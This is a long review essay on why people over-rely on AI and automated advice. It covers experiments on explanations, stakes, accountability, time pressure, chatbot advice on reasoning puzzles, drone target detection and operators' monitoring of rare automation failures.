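The first study, with 340 people, compared three sizes of maze. Without explanations, people followed more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. This fits the rule, since bigger mazes take longer to check. Highlighted paths made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but in the hardest ones, which were 50 squares by 50, they reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

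A second study replaced the highlighted path with a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which contained the same information but took more work to follow. People who saw the list followed more wrong suggestions than those who saw the highlighted path, and did no better than people who saw no explanation. In a small third study, one version of the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. These results are hard to explain if any explanation makes people trust an AI more, or if people are simply too lazy to check.

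The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because a wrong answer always came with a visible error. The highlighted path made checking easy and very likely to succeed. Many explanations do not help in either way. Irlenbusch cites an experiment in which explaining how a hiring algorithm weighted applicants' characteristics did not make people more willing to accept it. Such an explanation describes the algorithm in general but gives little help in checking its decision about a particular applicant. The maze studies did not test a language model's written reasons, but these are probably closer to the list of directions than to the highlighted path, because the reader has to work through them and may find no contradiction even if the answer is false.

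### Skipping a check that costs almost nothing

People sometimes skip checks that take only a glance, so time and effort can't be the only obstacles. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which many students skipped such checks. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. For some of them, an automated aid on the same screen signaled when to respond to the gauges and the map. The experimenters had told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid was not.

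On six occasions the aid recommended an action that the gauges or map contradicted. The students followed it 3.92 times on average. Almost a quarter followed it all six times, and only one person never did. The aid's instructions to act were right 94% of the time, but the students' average estimate was about 82%. By their own estimate, nearly one instruction in five was wrong, and they could have identified the wrong ones by glancing at an accurate instrument.

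The tracking task may explain part of this, because even a glance at the gauges took attention away from the moving target. The students also had little to lose from a mistake, so ignoring the gauges may have been a reasonable way to get through a long session. Ignoring the gauges would be a serious error in a real cockpit, where checking is just as easy but a mistake can do far more harm.

Skitka then asked whether people in such cases fail to look at the other evidence, or look at it and believe the computer anyway. Seventy other students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story that varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and generally went with whichever source was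 more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the earlier experiment had probably acted on the aid's instructions without looking at the instruments. This evidence is indirect, because a written story that states both readings and their reliability is much easier to judge than a busy display, but it suggests that people can weigh conflicting evidence sensibly once they have seen it.

### Whether higher stakes make people check more

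If the loss in the worked example rises from 100 minutes to 1,000, a check is worth up to 30 minutes instead of 3. People should therefore check more when more is at stake, as long as their checks do more good than harm. If a reviewer introduces more errors than they correct, higher stakes make the review more damaging.

To test the effect of high stakes, researchers need to compare similar decisions at low and high stakes, but they seldom do. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and noted that in several the risk was only part of the scenario. They list only one study, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, as having varied the risk. In that study, higher risk lowered people's trust in the AI compared with a human adviser, but it affected what they said about trust more than how much they relied on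 the advice. Asking people whether they would be more careful with an AI in a dangerous situation therefore probably exaggerates how much their behaviour would change.

The clearest support for the rule comes from the fourth maze study, which varied the reward for a correct answer. Each of 114 people solved some hard mazes for one cent and others for 50 cents, and they followed fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. But highlighting the AI's path reduced over-reliance roughly two and a half times as much as the fiftyfold increase in pay did, on the scale of the researchers' statistical models. The stakes were still tiny, and people stood to gain money rather than suffer harm.

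The results of another experiment with incentives are compatible with this one, though they seem to show the opposite. Irlenbusch reports that Greiner and colleagues found people relied more on an algorithm's advice when their pay depended on performance than when it was fixed. But Vasconcelos and colleagues counted only how often people followed wrong suggestions. Someone who cares more about getting the answer right should follow good advice more often and bad advice less often, so their overall reliance could rise or fall.

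Skitka's engine story also varied the stakes: the nearest airport was either close or far away. This had no effect on which source people followed. But people already had both readings and had nothing further to check. The distance affects how bad it would be to shut down the wrong engine, but not which engine is more likely to be failing.

Some experiments describe a grave scenario without varying the stakes. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and participants reported taking the task seriously. Most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. This is good evidence that a grave scenario doesn't stop people from following bad advice, but without a harmless version of the task for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the scenario made them more careful. The same limitation applies to Horowitz and Kahn's experiment and to the one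 with the West Point cadets, in which every participant had to identify military aircraft.

Holbrook and colleagues' participants also had no way to check the answer, because the symbol had disappeared and they had no other source, so they could only decide whom to believe. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Deferring to the robot made sense given those beliefs, but they were mistaken to think so highly of it when it had introduced itself as fallible.

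The task gave them little chance to find out, because nobody told them which answers were right and the robot's frequent disagreement was only weak evidence that something was wrong. A participant who was right 72% of the time and believed the robot was right 90% of the time would expect to disagree with it in about a third of the rounds. Chance alone would then produce six or more disagreements in 12 rounds about one time in six.

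One result hints that the stakes did matter. People who first thought they had seen civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who first thought they had seen enemies. Switching from civilian to enemy could mean killing an innocent person, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence. The difference could also reflect a general reluctance to fire, even in a simulation.

People may be warier of a machine's advice on moral questions. They may think a machine is better at remembering a symbol without thinking it is better at deciding who should live. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions, participants with a robot adviser often questioned whether it understood morality. None described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths. These findings come from participants' own accounts,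 which may not match how they acted.

### When danger also raises the cost of checking

In an emergency, errors and the delay from checking often both become more harmful. Suppose a check takes two minutes, and the loss from an error grows from 100 minutes to 1,000. The check now justifies a delay of up to 30 ordinary minutes. But if a fire is spreading and each minute of delay does as much harm as 20 ordinary minutes, the two-minute check does as much harm as an ordinary 40-minute delay and is no longer worth making. A deadline can make delay more harmful in the same way.

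This may help explain the result of a well-known experiment by Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled there twice. While the participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had used to enter. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had just seen it go into the wrong room.

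*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, Georgia Tech's account of the research, says the robot may have become an authority figure whom people were more likely to trust under time pressure. It also says that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. This difference suggests that the emergency increased reliance, but the results come from different experiments. Robinette and colleagues did not run a calm version of the evacuation, so they did not measure the effect of the danger.

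Participants also had some reason to follow the robot. Smoke filled the way they had come in, the robot was pointing somewhere else, and testing its advice would have taken time in a building that might be on fire. The robot had lost its way to a meeting room earlier, but that did not prove it would choose the wrong exit.

The time and effort of checking can't fully explain how people behaved in the smaller follow-up studies, where a glance at the room the robot pointed to would have been enough to raise doubts. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Georgia Tech reports that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and that some followed it even towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

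### Who bears the loss

The person who decides whether to check a recommendation may bear only part of the loss from an error. If an error sets an organisation back 100 minutes but sets the operator back the equivalent of 20, the three-minute check in the worked example is worth only 36 seconds to the operator. Holding people accountable, for example by making them justify their decisions, should bring the value they place on checking closer to its value to the organisation.

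Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched for targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. One possible reason is that pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft.

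Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias in two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. Like the pilot study, their work drew attention to whether participants felt accountable, which may matter more than what an experimenter tells them. But researchers can't assign that feeling at random. A careful pilot may both feel more responsible and check more often, so a link between the two would not show that making people feel responsible makes them check better.

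Accountability can also make people's decisions worse, depending on which mistakes bring blame. Irlenbusch describes research by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. Such workers may reject good advice to protect themselves. In an experiment by Feier and colleagues, also in Irlenbusch's survey, people were treated more leniently after a bad outcome if they had delegated the decision to a machine than if they had delegated it to another person or made it themselves.

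An operator who expects leniency for following the AI has less reason to look for errors. If they follow it without checking and it is wrong, they can blame the machine, but if they check, find a discrepancy and overrule it, they own the decision and take the blame if they are mistaken.

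## What time pressure does to reliance on AI

A deadline could change how people work with an AI in three ways. They may follow its advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. They may become worse at telling right advice from wrong. Or they may treat the advice as before but do their own thinking less well. Any of these can lead to more mistakes. To tell them apart, researchers need to compare how often people follow right and wrong advice with and without a deadline.

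### A timer on logic puzzles

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) asked people to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules that linked symptoms to five medicines. Two of the medicines were correct. The one that matched more symptoms earned a full point, and the other earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its recommendations averaged 0.70 points. It also gave a short reason, which participants could check against the rules.

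One group saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle. A second saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A third got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without advice, and a fourth had no AI. Participants under time pressure saw an overall countdown and a 60-second clock for each alien. The clock turned red at zero and kept counting, but people could still answer. Those without clocks also had some reason to hurry, because everyone had to treat as many aliens as possible in a fixed time and the best performer in each group won three dollars.

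In the first experiment, 159 participants worked through four five-minute blocks, with the clocks on in every other block. In the second, 316 participants each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the clocks. Over-reliance here is the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people's answers matched. Each cell gives the average without the clocks, then with them.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance | Average score |
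|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no AI | 63 → 41 | – | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| Experiment 1, advice first | 48 → 39 | 51% → 56% | 0.74 → 0.72 |
| Experiment 1, own answer first | 65 → 56 | 37% → 42% | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| Experiment 2, no AI | 86 → 44 | – | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| Experiment 2, advice first | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Experiment 2, own answer first | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% | 0.79 → 0.76 |

In the second experiment, the clocks increased over-reliance among people who saw the advice first (p = 0.008). The increase in the first experiment could have been chance (p = 0.13). One likely reason is that everyone in the first experiment worked both with and without clocks, and the pressure carried over. People who started without clocks were slow in that block, but people who had already done a block with clocks stayed fast after the clocks were removed. Swaroop and colleagues think people learned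 a quick way of working and kept it. Practice could also explain some of the extra speed, since nobody in the first experiment worked without clocks throughout.

The researchers could predict from people's behavior in the first block who would over-rely more in the remaining three, but only when the first block had clocks. Although the groups were small, with 59 and 41 people, the result is a reason to be careful about judging how someone will use an AI in an emergency from how they use it in calm conditions.

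The second experiment shows that people followed more bad advice under time pressure, but not whether they became worse at recognising it. Answering that requires knowing how often they followed the best recommendations, which Swaroop and colleagues did not report. If people followed 90% of the best recommendations without time pressure, they would have had to follow about 96% under pressure for d′, a measure of how well they distinguished good advice from bad, to stay the same.

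The extra reliance was not necessarily a mistake. The clocks cut the average score by 0.15 among people without an AI but only by 0.03 among those who saw its advice first. People working alone under time pressure averaged 0.51, well below the AI's 0.70, so rushed people had good reason to rely on it more. Some of the over-reliance also consisted of accepting the second-best medicine, which was correct and easy to verify. By a rough calculation from the averages, people who saw the advice first would earn about 12 points in 20 minutes without the clocks and 22 with them. The second result is much better if untreated patients come to harm, but it may not be if a wrong prescription kills.

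### When in the decision the pressure falls

One explanation for the extra reliance is anchoring, the tendency of people's final judgements to stay close to the first figure or answer they see. Moving away from an anchor takes effort, and someone short of time may stop too early. In support, Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people who had more time for a task were less anchored to the AI's recommendation and relied more on their own knowledge.

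If anchoring is the cause, a deadline should have a different effect when people form their own answer before seeing the AI's. Cao and colleagues (2023) studied this case and varied the time available at each step. According to Swaroop and colleagues, less time to study the problem before the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, while less time to reconsider after seeing its advice usually reduced it. The effects also varied with the type of task.

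Time pressure can therefore reduce reliance on AI. A person who has already committed to an answer needs time to decide that the AI's is better, and if that time runs out, they keep their own. This protects them from bad advice but also stops them from using good advice.

In the alien puzzles, over-reliance rose somewhat under time pressure even among people who answered first. They had a suggested 60 seconds for their own answer and 20 seconds to reconsider, so both steps were under pressure, and Swaroop and colleagues did not test them separately. A rushed first answer may leave people less sure of themselves and readier to switch, which would offset the effect of having little time to reconsider.

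### Thirty seconds with a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied a different situation, in which people had to ask for the AI's advice. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. ČT24's Czech television report *Lidé kapitulují před AI, varuje výzkum před dalekosáhlými dopady* gives an example: if five AIs write five programs in five minutes, how long would 100 AIs take to write 100 programs? The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is five.

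People could ask a chatbot next to each question for help. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, where the person hands over one operation but stays in charge of the reasoning.

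The first study had 359 participants and no time limit. The 121 people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. The other 238 got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly, although they consulted it only about half the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%.

The second study tested time pressure. Of its 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each question and 257 had no limit. The third study had no time limit. Of its 450 participants, 238 received money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. The table covers only questions on which people consulted the chatbot. Shaw and Nave do not report d′, and the values in that column are calculated from the follow rates.

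| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| Study 2, no limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

People consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of questions under the 30-second limit, compared with 53.9% without it, and followed both its right and wrong advice somewhat less often. Some of the drop in following advice may come from people who asked the chatbot but ran out of time before typing its answer, since a timeout counted as a wrong answer.

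It is harder to say whether the time limit made people less selective. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that it changed how differently people treated right and wrong advice (p = 0.10). Their best estimate is a loss of selectivity, but the plausible values range from a large loss to a slight gain. The study also had little room to detect a loss, because even without a limit, people followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice.

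The time limit clearly made people's answers worse. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6% on questions without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% on questions with it. Shaw and Nave argue that the chatbot reduced the effect of the limit when its advice was right. Among people who used it at least twice, accuracy with right advice fell by 9 points, from 80.0% to 71.3%, while overall accuracy fell by 17 points among people who used it once or never. But participants chose how often to use the chatbot, and the reduction does not appear when everyone is counted. In the combined data from all the studies, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and when it was set to give right answers.

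The term "cognitive surrender" also implies more about people's thinking than the experiments measured. Shaw and Nave counted it whenever someone consulted the chatbot, got a wrong answer and gave the same answer. But many people would have reached that wrong answer alone, and more than half of the answers in the group without the chatbot were wrong. Someone who had already settled on 100 minutes and asked the chatbot to confirm it would count as surrendering. The chatbot did harm accuracy, which fell well below the level of people without it, but the rate at which people followed wrong advice overstates how often it changed their minds.

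### Did the time limit triple the odds of surrender?

Press accounts describe a stronger effect. ČT24 reported that people depended on the AI most when they had little time, and did not check its reasoning. In an opinion article about military AI, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) wrote that the 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it.

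In the January 2026 version of their paper, Shaw and Nave sorted the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong into three outcomes: people followed the wrong answer, rejected it and found the right one, or rejected it and gave a different wrong answer. The odds of following the wrong answer rather than finding the right one were 3.19 times as high with the time limit as without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a roughly tenfold increase in the odds. This result comes from an analysis of the combined data, not from the main test in the second study.

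Under the time limit, people followed the wrong answer in 80.0% of cases, corrected it in 6.2% and replaced it with another error in 13.8%. The changes that Shaw and Nave report imply shares of roughly 76%, 18% and 6% without the limit. The odds of following the wrong answer rather than correcting it therefore roughly tripled, from about 76/18 = 4.2 to 80.0/6.2 = 12.9, but the share of cases in which people followed it rose by only about four percentage points. If every rejection counts as an override, as readers of the article might assume, the odds of following the wrong answer rather than overriding it rose by only about a quarter.

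By this analysis, people under the time limit rejected wrong answers nearly as often but seldom had time to find the right one. The four-point increase is uncertain because, in the second study's own figures, people followed wrong advice slightly less often under the limit (72.3%). The two analyses apparently counted some cases differently.

### Incentives, feedback and room to get worse

In the third study, people given incentives and feedback were much better at telling right advice from wrong on the same kind of puzzle. They followed slightly more right advice and much less wrong advice, and d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. If they had only become more sceptical, they would have followed less of both. The d′ values are approximate because they pool people who may differ greatly, and because the incentives may have changed which questions people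 asked about.

The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. A correct answer earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery, which gave people a reason to check. The feedback showed people when they had answered wrong, often because the chatbot had misled them, and they need that kind of evidence to learn how reliable the chatbot is.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, also found that incentives reduce reliance on wrong AI advice but don't eliminate it. In five experiments, the researchers chose difficult questions that the AI got wrong and let the 3,132 participants decline to answer. With the AI available, people hardly ever declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised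 wrong ones, people followed the AI less and declined more often, though still far less often than people without it. Since the advice was always wrong, these experiments can't show whether people became better at judging it or only more reluctant to use it.

None of Shaw and Nave's studies combined the time limit with incentives and feedback. That combination would have been a better test of how a deadline affects discrimination, because a group with a d′ of 1.2 has room to get worse. It would also have better matched the situation of a trained operator, who cares about the result and has had some practice at spotting the AI's errors.

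### When the AI itself is fast or slow

The AI's speed also affects how long a person has to think before its answer arrives. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared a fast assistant with a slower, more accurate one in virtual reality. Seventeen people watched the view from a drone flying over dim terrain and judged whether each object on the ground was a target. A marker appeared over each object for 2.5 seconds when it came into view, and people had to answer within that time. The marker turned red if the AI judged the object a target and blue if it did not. The fast assistant coloured the marker at once and was right 78% of the time, while the slow one took between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

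When the assistants were right, participants were about equally accurate with the fast one (87.1%) and the slow one (90.3%). When the assistants were wrong, accuracy was 50.2% with the fast one and 61.1% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice produces "blind compliance", while delayed advice conflicts with what the person has already seen.

Blind compliance is too strong a term for these results. There were only two possible answers, so a person who complied blindly would be wrong every time the assistant was wrong, but participants were still right on half of those trials. If every error on those trials came from following the assistant, the follow rates give a d′ of about 1.1 with the fast assistant and 1.6 with the slow one. Both are far higher than in the chatbot study without incentives, even though the drone operators had seconds instead of unlimited time.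 The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the drone operators had the advantage of seeing the object for themselves, which probably matters more than the length of the deadline.

The slow assistant may have done less damage because it was slow, but the experiment can't establish this. It was also more accurate, so its errors were rarer and participants had different experiences to learn from. Some people may also have answered before its advice appeared, and so had no advice to resist. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the six blocks of trials differed in which assistant people had or in workload.

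Baker and colleagues also tested whether brain signals could reveal what a person had seen before the AI's advice affected their answer. Participants wore a cap with 32 electrodes. For each object, software calculated how the signals from 16 of them varied together up to 0.8 seconds after the marker appeared. It learned to use these patterns to tell targets from other objects, based on trials that the person had answered correctly. It then classified the objects on other trials, including those the person got wrong. When the fast assistant was wrong, this method identified 70.1% of the objects correctly, while the participants identified 50.2%. With the slow assistant, the method identified 75.8%.

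The researchers then combined these predictions with people's answers in simulated teams, which software formed from answers that people had given alone. Without the brain signals, teams of eight were right 74.1% of the time when the fast assistant was wrong, and adding the signals raised this to 81.8%. Teams of four with the slow assistant improved from 85.9% to 92.8%. The analysis covers more than 11 million simulated decisions, but these reuse about 300 trials from each of 17 people, so their number adds little certainty. The software also chose the response times and the part of the session in which it could best separate the two kinds of object, which can make a method look better than it would be with new people. Nobody has yet tested the method during a live task.

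### Meeting an AI under pressure

A deadline may also change how people see themselves. In *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself* (Shajari, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 30 computing students watched an AI play Pac-Man. It occasionally asked them which way to go. In one five-minute round they had unlimited time to reply, and in the other the AI ignored any reply that took more than five seconds. Half the students had the unlimited round first.

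Trust in the AI ended up about equally high in both groups. But 8 of the 15 students who started with the five-second limit said their self-confidence had fallen, compared with none of the 15 who started without it. Since people weigh their trust in an AI against their confidence in themselves, lower self-confidence could make them rely on the AI more even if they trust it no more than before.

The study measured attitudes, not reliance, so it did not test that last step. Everyone had also been through both rounds before answering, so the difference comes from the order of the rounds and not from urgency itself. The students were advising the AI, whereas usually the AI advises the person. With 15 people in each group, the result is best seen as a reason to study first encounters more closely. It fits with the alien puzzles, where people who had worked under the clocks kept their fast habits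 after the clocks were gone.

Shajari and colleagues also describe two experiments on older kinds of decision aid. Tatasciore and Loft found that high time pressure made people less accurate and increased the workload they felt. Showing people more about how the aid worked improved their accuracy but did not remove the effect of time pressure. Rieger and Manzey found that time pressure tended to reduce accuracy, and that people using an aid did worse than the aid alone.

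### Whose answer stands when time runs out

Much of the disagreement between these results makes sense if people who run out of time keep whatever answer they already have. Suppose that a person who finishes evaluating the AI's advice follows it 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. A deadline then lets them finish only a share s of their evaluations. If the AI's answer came first, they keep it whenever they don't finish, so their follow rates are

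right advice: 0.9s + (1 − s)

wrong advice: 0.4s + (1 − s)

If their own answer came first, they keep that instead, so they switch to right advice at a rate of 0.9s and to wrong advice at a rate of 0.4s. When s is one half, a person who saw the advice first follows 95% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, while a person who answered first switches to right advice in 45% of cases and to wrong advice in 20%. The deadline has made both people worse at telling right advice from wrong, halving the gap between the two rates from 50 points to 25. However, the person who saw the advice first now follows wrong advice more often than before, and the person who answered first follows it less often.

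This would explain why over-reliance rose among people who saw the advice first in the alien puzzles, and why people in Cao and colleagues' work relied on the AI less when they had little time to reconsider. It also fits the chatbot study, where people had to use part of their 30 seconds to ask for the AI's answer. With the slow drone assistant, people had about a second to form an impression before the advice arrived. None of these experiments was designed to test this explanation, and it does not explain the small rise in over-reliance among people who answered the alien puzzles first.

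The kind of time limit also matters. In the alien puzzles, people worked against a clock but were allowed to finish, so someone in a hurry could save time by accepting the advice. In the chatbot and drone studies, a late answer counted as a mistake. A strict limit can therefore lower accuracy simply because some people don't finish, even if it doesn't change how they judge the AI.

Some differences between people also persisted under time pressure. In the second alien experiment, those who over-relied more in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten as well, whether or not the clocks were on. The half who over-relied less did better than both the AI alone and people without an AI, while the other half did not beat the AI under pressure. On hard puzzles with the clocks on, this second half scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. Swaroop and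 colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. In the chatbot study, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice, and there was no sign that the time limit changed this.

Nearly all of the participants were new to the task, and those given the alien puzzles had to reason through unfamiliar rules. An expert may recognise a bad recommendation at a glance, so a deadline would affect them little. But an expert who normally catches errors through slow, careful checks can lose more accuracy under a deadline than a beginner who would have missed those errors anyway.

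## Monitoring under workload and missing rare failures

In most of the timed experiments, people were given advice and knew they had to judge it. Someone who supervises an autonomous system must first notice that there is something to judge, usually while busy with other work. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a literature review, describes this problem as an automation conundrum. The more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and be able to step in.

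*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an Eastern Airlines crash that fits this pattern. The crew were preoccupied with a light in the cockpit and didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged. It had given them no bad advice that they could have rejected. The plane slowly lost height in clear weather until it crashed.

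### How a supervisor loses track

Monitoring suffers when other tasks draw a supervisor's attention away from the system. Gouraud and colleagues cite evidence that operators look at the raw information less often when automation handles a task than when they do it themselves.

A supervisor who stops following the readings gradually loses situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Understanding and anticipation depend on perception, so the supervisor's picture of the situation becomes outdated, and they may misinterpret the next reading they see.

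As a result, operators notice the failure late or not at all. If they do notice it, they must work out what the system was doing, what went wrong and how to fix it, perhaps using manual skills they have hardly practised. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

In one analysis of reports to NASA's aviation safety database, 77% of the incidents that suggested over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. This supports a link between over-reliance and poor monitoring, but the analysis covers only cases that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often pilots look away from an autopilot without incident.

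### When other tasks compete for attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In a flight simulation, 40 people did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

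After about 20 minutes, people who also had other tasks to do were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability changed. The routine was no harder to monitor in the busy condition, so the other tasks probably drew attention away from it. People have a reason to keep checking a routine when its reliability keeps changing, but not when it stays the same for 20 minutes.

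Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) point out in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that many researchers infer complacency from a missed failure, even though someone who checks the system as often as they should will still miss some failures. To show that a person was complacent, researchers need to compare how often the person checked the system with how often it would have been best to check.

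People can also look at an automated task without paying attention to it. Merritt and colleagues cite two experiments in which moving the task to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing it, did not eliminate complacency.

People may still miss failures on a long shift even when monitoring is their only task. Gouraud and colleagues report estimates that people's minds wander from what they are doing between 24% and 60% of the time. In one flight simulator study, pilots' minds wandered more under higher levels of automation when they had no need to interact with it. Older vigilance research found that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. People who only had to monitor did well in the 1993 experiment, but their sessions lasted 30 minutes and contained failures to find, so the results may not apply to a night watch on which nothing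 happens.

### Why rare failures are easy to miss

Rarity makes failures harder to catch even for someone who never looks away. Signal detection theory shows why. Here a false alarm is an intervention when the system is working. An ideal observer weighs the evidence in each case and steps in only when the odds favour it by more than a threshold:

β = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

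where p is the share of cases that are failures. In the standard model, the share of failures they catch is

Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′)

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Suppose d′, the observer's ability to tell failures from normal cases, is 2. If half of all cases are failures and both errors cost the same, β is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the observer catches Φ(1), or 84%. If only 2% are failures, β rises to 49 and the observer catches Φ(1 − 1.95), or 17%. If a miss then costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, β falls to 0.98 and the share returns to 84%.

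| Failures per 1,000 cases | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Share caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 84% | 79 | 79 |
| 20 | 1 | 17% | 17 | 2 |
| 20 | 50 | 84% | 3 | 158 |
| 1 | 50 | 31% | 0.7 | 6 |

The observer is equally perceptive in every row. In the second row, they miss 17 of 20 failures because catching about 13 more would cause over 150 extra false alarms, which isn't worthwhile if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. In the third row, a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so catching those failures is worthwhile, but only about one in ten interventions responds to a real failure. If failures are as rare as one in 1,000, the best threshold for intervening catches only 31% of them, even when a miss is 50 times as bad.

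Experiments on rare targets match the direction of this calculation. Gouraud and colleagues cite a study by Manly and others in which people detected a larger share of signals when signals were more common. But unlike the ideal observer, people don't examine every case fully. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wolfe and others showing that people are more likely to stop searching too soon when targets are rare. Stopping early leaves them with less evidence, so their d′ falls as well.

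Suppose a supervisor sets the right threshold for acting, given how serious a miss would be, but examines only a quarter of the cases and lets the rest pass. They will catch about 21% of failures, compared with 84% if they examined every case. Reminding them how serious a miss is could make them readier to act on what they see, but it helps with the other cases only if it also makes them examine more of them.

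### Taking back control

Catching a failure is useful only if the person can then take over. How well they take over seems to depend on the degree of automation, meaning how much of the job the system does. Some systems only gather or analyse information, while others choose an action or carry it out.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) built on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues. In those experiments, as the degree of automation rose, people's workload tended to fall and routine performance improved, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The average rank correlation with the degree of automation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for manual performance after a failure. This pattern is known as the lumberjack effect, because taller trees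 fall harder. It looked strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, though at most six of the experiments made that comparison. The analysis used only rankings, so it shows the direction of these effects but not their size in seconds or errors.

The pattern has exceptions. In a 1999 experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people recovered worse from failures when the system had been carrying out the actions. But when it chose between options for them, they had a lower workload and better situation awareness. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such experiments to predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple systems.

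Griffiths and colleagues tested the effect with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. Over three half-hour sessions, 30 pairs of aircraft were on course to pass too close together. The automation dealt with 24 pairs and missed six. For half the students, it highlighted every pair converging at the same altitude and left them to judge which pairs were in danger. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher.

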